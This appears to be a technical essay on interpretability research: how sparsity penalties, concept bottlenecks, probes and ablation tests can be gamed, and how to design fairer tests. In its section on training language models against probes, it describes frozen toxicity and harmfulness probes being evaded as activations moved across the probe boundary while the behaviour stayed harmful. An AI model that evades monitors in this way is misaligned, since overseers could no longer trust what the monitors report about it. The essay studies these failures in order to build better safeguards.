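| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's activations on unwanted text | 50 | 13 million |
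| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, when their loss on general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model, but its loss fell faster at first. They think some of the knowledge may have been easier to recover than the rest.

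Roland and colleagues had more reason to expect copies, because they let the shared weights learn from half of the batches on the four subjects. But after retraining on 512 passages from a deleted subject, their model recovered about as little as one trained on filtered text. Their model may still have retained some knowledge of the subject, since even a filtered model learns related knowledge from other text. Both would recover more with more retraining.

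### Knowing where without knowing how

These methods let a designer turn an ability on or off, but they don't explain how the network performs it. Roland and colleagues could bring back a model's ability in a subject by gradually restoring the output of that subject's block, with no change in general performance. They could also switch on several blocks together, although they had never trained them that way. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says it has not used the method in any production model and may never do so.

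The evidence meets only half of the stricter definition of a localized computation. Deleting a virology block removes much of the network's ability to predict text about viruses, so the block is necessary. It is not sufficient, because that ability also depends on the rest of the network for grammar, general knowledge and everything else the task requires. The neurons inside the block may be as polysemantic as any others, and the experiments with removable subjects did not examine what each one represents.

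The label on a block can also be too narrow. The channel that Cloud and colleagues reserved for "California" was closely aligned with the model's output directions for Oregon, Colorado and Texas, and strengthening it produced text about American states in general. Someone relying on the label would have misjudged what the channel does, even though the designer had chosen its place and training signal.

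Knowing where a computation happens still helps people understand it, because they have fewer neurons to examine first. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring a block's activity to detect when a model is using a particular ability. Both uses require the designer to know in advance which ability to look for and to have examples of it. If the labels are complete, masks may not be necessary. Roland and colleagues got similar results by training a model on filtered text and then adding a small removable adapter for each subject, though the adapters worked less well when several were active at once.

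## How can a network score well without becoming easier to understand?

Penalties for sparsity and modularity give a designer less control than gradient masks do. The designer adds a score to the training objective, and training finds some arrangement of weights that improves it. In symbols, training minimizes:

L(θ) + λ × S(φ(θ))

θ stands for the network's weights, L is the task loss, and φ(θ) is the part of the network that the score covers, such as weight sizes or the activations of one layer. The score S is lower for networks that look easier to interpret, and λ sets how much S counts. Training favours any change that raises the task loss by less than λ times the reduction in S.

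This objective doesn't measure how well a person can understand the network. A penalty works as intended if the changes that lower S also help someone write a short description that predicts the network's behaviour. Training games the score if S falls but such descriptions get no better. The biggest risk comes from changes that don't affect the task loss, because any reduction in S then improves the objective.

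### Rescaling a neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight, from a neuron in another module, and one outgoing weight, to a neuron in its own module. Both weights are 1, and there is no bias. For an input x, the neuron contributes 1 × ReLU(1 × x) to the next layer. Dividing the incoming weight by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 10 gives 10 × ReLU(0.1 × x), which equals the original contribution for every x.

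| | Incoming weight (crosses between modules) | Outgoing weight (stays inside) | Crossing share of squared weight | Crossing share of absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Rescaled | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Either one, normalized | 1.41 | 0.71 | 80% | 67% |

The crossing share of squared weight falls from one half to about one in 10,000, but the neuron depends on the other module exactly as much as before. An L2 penalty would discourage such an extreme change, because the total squared weight rises from 2 to about 100, but it wouldn't rule out milder ones.

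Filan and colleagues anticipated this problem when they trained networks with their eigenvalue penalty, writing that rescaling doesn't make a network more modular "in any real sense". After every gradient step, they multiplied each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by √2/x and its outgoing weights by x/√2, where x is the square root of the sum of squares of the incoming weights and bias. This leaves the network's function unchanged. They chose √2 to suit a standard method of setting the starting weights. The last row of the table applies this rule to the example. A crossing share of 80 percent is no more correct than 50 percent, but both versions of the neuron now get the same score, so rescaling can't improve it.

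The normalization blocks only this change. In the unpruned networks, the penalty still seems to have improved the clustering score by changing the sizes of the weights in some other way.

### Other routes to a better score

Rescaling is one of at least five ways to improve a score without making the network easier to understand:

| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | the sizes of weights, but not the function | the ReLU neuron above |
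| Moving computation | work shifts to parts the score doesn't cover | SoLU models keep some features in weak activations |
| Spreading | one large contribution becomes many small ones | many weak connections between modules |
| Coding in magnitudes | the exact size of a value carries extra information | a "yes" of 0.6 and a "yes" of 0.9 have different meanings |
| Structure without function | the wiring changes, but not the division of work | clusters that don't specialize |

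A network can improve a score based on squared weights by spreading the signal between modules over many small weights. A single weight of 1 between two modules adds 1 to the total squared weight between them. If 100 identical copies replace the sending neuron, each with a weight of 0.01, they transmit the same total signal but add only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Their absolute weights still sum to 1, so this spreading would not improve a score based on absolute weights.

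The last route can be hard to recognize because the structure is real, as in the pruned vision transformer of *Sparse but Not Simpler*. A real change in function can also improve one score and leave another unchanged. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) used a penalty that arranges neurons in space. Neurons with related effects on the output formed clusters, but individual neurons were no more selective. This would help someone find the neurons behind a prediction, but not describe each neuron.

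### Concepts that carry hidden information

Some of the clearest evidence of gaming comes from concept bottleneck models. These networks first estimate which named concepts are present in an input, then predict a label from those estimates. A network for skin lesions might estimate whether an image shows dots or streaks, then use those estimates to predict melanoma. A doctor can check the estimates and correct any that are wrong. Training commonly minimizes the task loss plus λ times the concept error, so concept accuracy acts as the interpretability score.

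Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, used a simple task to show how such a model can store extra information. There are two concepts, and the label is "yes" if either is present. The values in this version are invented:

| Concept 1 present? | Concept 2 present? | Correct label | Model's value for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
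| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | either | yes | 0.9 |

If values above 0.5 count as "present", the model always classifies concept 1 correctly. But the final layer can also get the label from this value alone by checking whether it is above 0.25. With λ = 0.01 and the usual logarithmic loss, using 0.4 instead of 0.1 adds only about 0.004 to the objective on those examples. If someone then corrects the value from 0.4 to its true value of 0, the final layer predicts the wrong label.

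Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. Two models trained on coloured shapes had perfect accuracy on both concepts and labels, and differed only in λ. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a final layer trained on the true concepts, but the one with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points less accurate. Raising λ reduced this leakage but didn't eliminate it. When λ was above about 10, the models sometimes failed to learn the task, or leakage rose again.

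The stored information may be unrelated to the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", which helps it predict the label "male".

Removing magnitudes is a simple way to test whether they carry information. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained models to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types using concepts such as the shape of the feet. In one version, the concept labels came from an AI model called CLIP. Setting every concept to its label reduced the standard design's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 percent. Poor labels might have explained that drop, so the researchers also rounded the model's own concept values to 0 or 1. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a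 similar amount, so the final layer must have been using the exact values. In another version, the concepts were those that determined a robot's type, and their labels were accurate. Setting these concepts to their true values raised accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 percent.

Storing hidden information helps a model more when its list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a model to use only the listed concepts can make its predictions much worse. Some designs therefore let information bypass the list. ECBM, which Skirzyński and colleagues tested, predicts the label from its encoding of the image until someone corrects a concept. A leakage score computed only from the concept values could be close to zero for such a model and would reveal little about how it reaches its answers.

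Information can also be spread over several concepts. The main score that Parisini and colleagues propose measures how much more each concept's value reveals about the label than the true concept does. Suppose two values each shift slightly up or down at random, in the same direction if the label is "yes" and in opposite directions if it is "no". Neither value alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. Parisini and colleagues consider such joint effects generally minor, and their score tracked the damage from correcting concepts across eight datasets.

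### Errors in the search for an explanation

A good score can also be misleading even if training did not exploit the score. Many scores depend on a search, such as one for the smallest circuit that performs a task, and the search may find a circuit that fits by chance, as happened with Drori's nonsense rule about "when" and "is". This resembles gaming, but here the analyst overfits the explanation while the network's weights stay fixed.

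Many explanations can fit even a very small network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched for circuits in networks that compute logic gates, such as "A and B", and found several circuits and interpretations for the same network. It found the same in networks with random, untrained weights that happened to compute a gate, so training can't have been the cause.

A statistical control may not catch the error either. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) grouped attention heads that tended to be active together. One group passed a careful comparison with random groupings, which suggested that the pattern was real. Removing a circuit should do more damage than removing a random set of heads of the same size, but removing this group improved the model's predictions, especially on inputs that had not been used to find the group.

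The two problems need different controls. To detect gaming, researchers can compare a network trained on the score with one that was not, using tests that were not part of training. To detect overfitting, they can repeat the search on a random network, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size in OpenAI's sparse models only after training, so gradient descent could not exploit the pruning procedure, and doubts about those circuits mainly concern the search that found them.

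If networks were trained to minimise circuit size, both problems could occur together. Training would favour networks in which the search finds small circuits, even if those circuits are misleading.

### The argument against training on interpretability tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a general argument against this kind of training in a 2022 essay. In the later version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of unwanted thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

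Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responds to this general concern in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He argues that gradient descent usually finds the easiest way to lower the loss. If the network could remove the penalty either by changing its behaviour as intended or by evading the tool, training should favour the intended change whenever it raises the task loss less than evasion would. The tool can therefore work even if it is possible to evade, as long as evading it is harder than learning the desired solution.

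Both arguments can be right, because c and e vary by case. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the network's output, so e is zero and Nanda's reply gives no protection. A truly simpler computation may be hard to achieve, as the large compute penalty for weight sparsity suggests. But a model that can already tell toxic text from harmless text might easily learn to write toxic text less often.

Much also depends on what the tool can follow. Most of the relevant experiments use probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a network's activations. Suppose that a network represents toxicity with strength t, along a direction at an angle α to the one the probe measures. The probe's score is then:

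t × cos α

The network can lower the score by reducing t, which is the intended change, or by rotating its representation until α is 90 degrees. If researchers refit the probe after each step, α returns to about zero, so rotation doesn't keep the score low. The remaining ways to evade the probe, such as representing toxicity in a form that this kind of probe can't detect, are harder.

Nanda still worries more about probes that researchers regularly retrain than about frozen ones. If a frozen probe fails, researchers can probably fit a new one after training. Repeatedly retraining the probe pushes the network to evade any probe of that kind, and he expects that eventually none will work.

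### What happened when probes became part of training

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two ways of using a probe to train Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google. The first method trained the model to predict toxic internet comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity to the loss. Gradients passed through the probe, so training could directly adjust the activations to lower the probe's score. In the second method, the model wrote five replies to each comment, the probe selected the most and least toxic replies, and training made the model prefer the least toxic one.

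They then tested the model on 100 prompts and trained new probes on its activations. The last column gives the new probes' AUC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, probe penalty | 35% | 0.957–0.973 |
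| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 22 to 23 percent of replies were toxic. The penalty made little difference to behaviour, since 38 and 35 percent differ by only three replies. The probes used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958 instead of 0.974, so training may have hidden some toxicity from them. Using probes to select preferences worked much better, and toxicity remained easy to detect afterwards. Surprisingly, toxicity became harder to detect when a text classifier selected the preferences, even though that method used no information about activations. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

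A later experiment compared frozen and updated probes more directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models of seven to 14 billion parameters to be less harmful or more honest, using only probes to define the goal. For a single probe with score z, where positive values indicate the unwanted property, the loss on each token is:

max(0, 1 + z)

This is zero once z falls to −1 or below. A second term limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

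With frozen probes, probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every model. The activations had only moved across the probe's fixed boundary. This is a clear case of gaming and fits Yudkowsky's argument.

When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment with updated probes, a score for honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The models kept at least 95 percent of their scores on general tests.

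New probes also still worked, contrary to what Nanda feared. Their AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to the values before training. The harmfulness figures measure how well the probes use activations to distinguish harmful from harmless answers in an existing dataset, so a probe might do worse on the harmful answers that the trained model still writes. Longer or stronger training could also have a different effect.

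Even the updated probes did not fully specify the desired behaviour. The models almost never refused a harmful request outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were incoherent, especially those from one model. Training had reduced harmful content without teaching the models what to write instead. The honesty experiments did not have this problem, and their answers stayed coherent.

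Another way to prevent evasion is to run the probe on activations that training cannot change. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. They ran each correction through a frozen copy of the original model and used probes on the copy's activations to determine the reward. Training could therefore raise the reward only by changing the text the model wrote, not by changing how it represented the same text.

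The full system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The corrections themselves contributed 13 points, and leaving them in the text contributed 35 by making the model more careful in the rest of its answer. Training accounts for only part of the improvement, since the original model made about 31 percent fewer false claims without any training when it used the same monitoring and left its corrections in the text.

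Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had gamed the reward. It could have lowered its error count by making fewer claims, but outside the corrections it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. The reward probes also worked equally well on the trained model's activations. The researchers conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, as Nanda's argument implies, but they add that further training might change this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and did the final evaluation, so the results could miss any errors common to both steps.

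A probe can also stop working when nothing has rewarded the model for evading it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training because the model's representations had drifted. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted without labels, restored their accuracy in all nine cases tested. A failed probe therefore does not by itself show that the model is gaming it, and researchers should first check whether realigning the probe helps.

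The same work found a failure that realignment can't repair. One objective trained a model's activations to match a reconstruction based on what a probe could recover. For example, if an activation is (3, 1) and the probe recovers only the first number, the reconstruction is (3, 0). Training can remove the mismatch by changing the activation to (3, 0). The probe then accounts for the whole activation, but only because training erased the second number. New probes also lost accuracy, which indicates that training deleted the information instead of moving it to a direction the original probe didn't measure.

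## Which training targets and tests are harder to game?

Dividing a neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 can hide a connection from a penalty on weight size, but it doesn't affect a limit on the number of nonzero weights. Hard limits like this block some ways to game a measure, but the remaining parts of the network can still perform complicated computations, so those parts still need testing.

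### Exact zeros and small weights

If the weight from one neuron to another is exactly zero, the second neuron receives nothing through that direct connection, and no later weight can restore the signal. A person reading the network can therefore ignore the connection on every input, including untested ones.

A penalty gives no such guarantee, because training will keep a connection that lowers the task loss by more than the penalty adds. Training may also find a way to send the same signal with a smaller penalty. A simple check is to zero every weight that the penalty has made small, then measure the loss again. For the rescaled neuron, this would zero a weight of only 0.1 but remove the neuron's whole contribution.

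Exact zeros still permit a good deal:

- Two neurons with no direct connection can communicate through a third. In a transformer, one can write to a channel of the residual stream that the other reads.
- A neuron with two remaining inputs can respond to two unrelated concepts, as many nodes do in the harder circuits of OpenAI's sparse models.
- As with a penalty, values can carry extra information in their exact sizes, and computation can move to parts that the limit doesn't cover.

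Training also can't exceed a hard limit, however much doing so would reduce the loss. If a task needs one more connection than the limit allows, the network has to do without it or lose another.

### Why one ablation can mislead

Suppose a network outputs "yes" when the total contribution from three parts is positive. Part A contributes +4, B −4 and C +1. Someone proposes that only C matters and tests this by removing A and B together.

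| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |

The proposed test, in the second row, gives exactly the original total. But if A and B were irrelevant, changing how much of each remains shouldn't change the answer. Choosing both shares at random between 0 and 1 gives the wrong answer 28 percent of the time. An adversary looking for the most damaging choice would pick the last row.

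A search for the smallest circuit can easily settle on a set of parts like this one.

### From estimated importance to adversarial ablation

Researchers have developed tests of this kind mainly for parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. The parts don't have to correspond to neurons or attention heads.

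Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Testing every combination of removed parts would take far too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered to the output. They ran the network with only the k highest-scoring parts and trained the parts to reproduce the original output. This recovered known mechanisms in three toy networks, with small errors. But the method tested only one ablation per input, its estimates could be inaccurate, and the user had to choose k.

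Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with random partial ablations. A small auxiliary network predicts the importance, g, of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the part by:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength. Training penalizes high values of g but also requires the output to stay the same, so g should be low only for parts the network can do without.

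In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the method recovered all five directions, with lengths within about 1 percent of the true ones. The lengths from the earlier method were about 10 percent too short. The new results also suggested that one matrix in another toy network works as a single unit, though the earlier method had split it into about 100 parts. The researchers blame that split on a poor choice of k.

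Random ablations measure average damage, and in a large network they may almost never include the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that adjusts r to cause as much damage as possible. Using this method on a language model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 parts in use, of which a typical token needed 205.

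One of their examples shows how much the choice of ablation matters. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". The researchers searched twice for the parts of the model that produce this prediction, once with a single fixed ablation and once with random and adversarial ablations.

| Parts found | Probability of "her", fixed ablation | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
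|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit omits the parts that hold back competing predictions, a weakness that only the adversary exposed. Random ablation missed it. The circuit looks convincing because it has two clear pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting a verb that a pronoun might follow, and it still works when "lady" replaces "princess". The pathways seem to be real, since nearly the same parts stand out in the larger circuit. But the small circuit's predictions were much more confident than those of the model it was supposed to explain, which was a warning sign even without an adversary.

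### When the adversary is too strong

An adversary can also make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose C contributes 2 and determines the answer. Another 200 parts play no useful role on this input, but half of them add 0.05 each and the other half subtract 0.05 each. These contributions cancel, so the total is 2. An adversary that removes only the 100 positive contributions reduces the total to −3.

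Bushnaq and colleagues address this by making the adversary choose one ablation for a whole batch of inputs. On another input, the interference from those 100 parts would have a different mix of signs, and removing them would typically change the total by only about 0.5. But if A and B cancel in the same way on most inputs, removing A does damage on most of them, and the restricted adversary can still find that ablation. The test on "her" used a single prompt, so it didn't have the protection of sharing an ablation between inputs, and interference may explain part of the collapse. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the larger circuit survived much better.

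It is still unclear how strong the adversary should be. With the restriction in place, 20 search steps moved the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and 320 steps moved them by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust than this, but they don't think it should withstand every possible ablation. They suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model.

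Their work also illustrates how a hard limit can fall short. Every part has to be a rank-one matrix, which reads along one direction and writes along another. Some parts still seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the incoming signal was strongly positive along the reading direction and the other when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a part in two doesn't reduce the number of parts used on any input, so the researchers added a penalty that rises slightly faster than how often a part is used:

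cost = n × log₂(1 + n)

Here n is the number of tokens on which the part matters. The penalty is about 4,480 for one part used on 500 tokens and about 3,990 in total for two parts used on 250 tokens each. Training now favors separating the two computations, but it still relies on a penalty, and the researchers aren't confident that this one is the best.

### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

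Ablation tests whether parts matter, but an explanation usually also includes claims about what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test those claims by swapping activations between inputs.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. A proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C is irrelevant. If this is right, A's activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because both first numbers are greater than 3. B's activations should not be swapped between these inputs, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can be replaced with one from any input.

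The method starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that the explanation calls important, it picks a random input on which that part should have the same meaning, then repeats the procedure for the parts that feed into it. Parts that the explanation calls unimportant get their activations from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. Its performance is often expressed as:

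recovered = (random loss − loss after swapping) ÷ (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is what the network would get if someone shuffled its answers among the inputs.

Replacing a part's activation with one from another input has several advantages over removing the part. The replacement is an activation that the part actually produces, unlike a zero or an average. It can also avoid triggering a backup. If a second part takes over only when the first is inactive, replacing the first part's activation with its average may trigger the second and make the first look unnecessary. An activation from another input is normal but often wrong, so performance falls. The researcher also has to state exactly what each part is supposed to represent before running the test.

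Causal scrubbing can miss errors that cancel out. The standard procedure uses the same random input for all the supposedly unimportant parts that feed into a given part. Suppose A and B contribute +4 and −4 on one input, and +1 and −1 on another. Taking both from the second input leaves the total unchanged, so the claim that they don't matter passes the test. Taking A from the second input and B from the first would change the total by −3 and reveal the problem. Choosing a separate input for each part is stricter, though it can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

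Averages can hide errors too. If interference makes a network fail on one input in ten, swapping may make it fail on a different tenth of inputs. The average loss stays the same, but the explanation is wrong about when the network fails. Comparing predictions input by input would catch this.

An explanation can also pass because it claims very little. For example, "the whole network computes the answer" permits hardly any harmful swaps. Other explanations contain more than they need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to published circuits and found two that approximated the model about as well with 20 percent of their connections removed. A good score therefore needs to come with a measure of how long and how specific the explanation is.

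The test may also be too strict. An explanation that gets the main route right but leaves out many small contributions can lose some performance at every swap, and the losses add up. A low score therefore doesn't show whether an explanation is incomplete or wrong. Redwood Research describes the method as a meaningful test that cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, which seems fair.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. Researchers still have to know which algorithm to look for, which Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes as a clear limitation. It turns to interchange intervention training, which trains a network so that swapping its activations has the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. Because the test is now the training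 target, passing the same swaps afterwards is weak evidence, and a fair test would need swaps or inputs that training didn't use.

### An experiment that keeps training and judging apart

To combine these safeguards, researchers could train several small language models on Python code, each with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. They would choose the model size, learning rate and stopping point using only the task loss and the number of weights. Before training, they would write down the measures they will use to judge the results, such as how well short descriptions predict when single weights matter, how many parts a circuit needs to survive adversarial ablation, and how well people predict the model's behaviour.

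Naming the main measure in advance makes it harder to report only the favourable results. Mayner did this in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* when comparing ways to group the parts of a decomposition, and the main measure performed worse than another.

The sparse models need at least two comparisons. One is with dense models that have the same loss, since a worse model may be easier to describe because it does less. The other is with models that have the same number of nonzero weights in randomly chosen positions, trained to the same loss. If these are as easy to understand as the sparse models, the benefit comes from having few connections, not from which connections training chose. Shuffling the weights of the finished network is a control that takes less compute, but it only suits measures of wiring alone, because a shuffled network can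 no longer do the task.

The researchers would then have to account for the performance that their explanation leaves out. The work on adversarial ablation shows why a small increase in loss can be deceptive. Keeping only the parts of a language model with an importance above zero raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94. But the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so the explanation lost the benefit of the rest. With random partial ablations, the corresponding share of training was 27 percent.

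Finally, two groups of people would predict where the model will fail on new kinds of input. One group would have studied the explanation, and the other would have seen only examples of the model's behaviour. The explanation is useful to the extent that the first group predicts more accurately. The inputs should include some on which the model succeeds, so that nobody can score well by always predicting failure.

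Researchers have already tried most of these steps separately:

| Step | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by a measure that training didn't use | Gao and colleagues trained with few weights and measured circuit size | they also used circuit size to compare designs |
| Match the loss | Yan and colleagues compared circuits only when losses differed by at most 0.001 | most of their comparisons involved one replaced matrix in a finished model |
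| Compare with random wiring | Filan and colleagues shuffled weights, and Bebchuk and Shavit used random masks | neither studied language models |
| Account for lost performance | Bushnaq and colleagues converted it into a share of training | the model was an ordinary dense one |
| Predict new failures | Gao and colleagues did this for their bracket circuit | no comparison with people who saw only behaviour |

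Yan and colleagues come closest to following the whole procedure. They ranked parts on one set of examples, tested them on another, measured both sufficiency and necessity, and repeated a test on the same parts with a second kind of ablation. Nobody seems to have published a study that trains networks for interpretability and then applies all five steps to them. The most important untried step may be comparing people who have an explanation with people who don't, because people can often guess a model's failures from its past behaviour.

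### When a held-out measure becomes a target

A measure can become a target even if it is never part of the training objective. Suppose researchers use a measure with a random error of about 5 points to compare 20 designs that are equally easy to understand. The highest score will be about 9 points above the design's true value on average, because it is the highest of 20. Testing the top-scoring design again on new text would remove this advantage.

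Testing on new text doesn't fix a flaw in the measure itself. A score based only on a neuron's strongest responses will favour designs that push other features into weak responses, as SoLU did. Choosing between finished designs exploits such flaws more slowly than gradient descent, which can adjust every weight at every step. But the effect can build up over many papers as researchers adopt whatever did well on a popular score. Barez and colleagues list the gap between proxies and what they stand for as an open problem.

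The adversarial method includes a score that is useful only if it is kept out of training. Bushnaq and colleagues monitor how well the model performs under one fixed ablation that keeps only the important parts. They report that adding this score to the training objective makes an almost perfect result trivial to get, without capturing more of what the model does. In the extreme case, someone could invent a separate part for every training input that produces the right output, and ignore how the original network works. This lookup table would get a perfect score on the fixed test but fail under random and adversarial ablations, because parts invented for other inputs would interfere when some of their strength remained.

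They therefore evaluate the decomposition with a new adversary that takes more steps than the one used in training. This is a sensible safeguard, but if they repeatedly tuned the method to withstand the new adversary, that adversary would become a target too. Researchers can guard against this by using the final measure only once, after fixing all the design choices, and reporting how many designs they compared before then. If they change the design after a disappointing result, they need another measure for the next round.

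A test of how well people can predict a network's behaviour is harder to exhaust, because each new kind of input gives them something new to predict. But researchers could still come to favour networks that are predictable mainly on the inputs they usually test.
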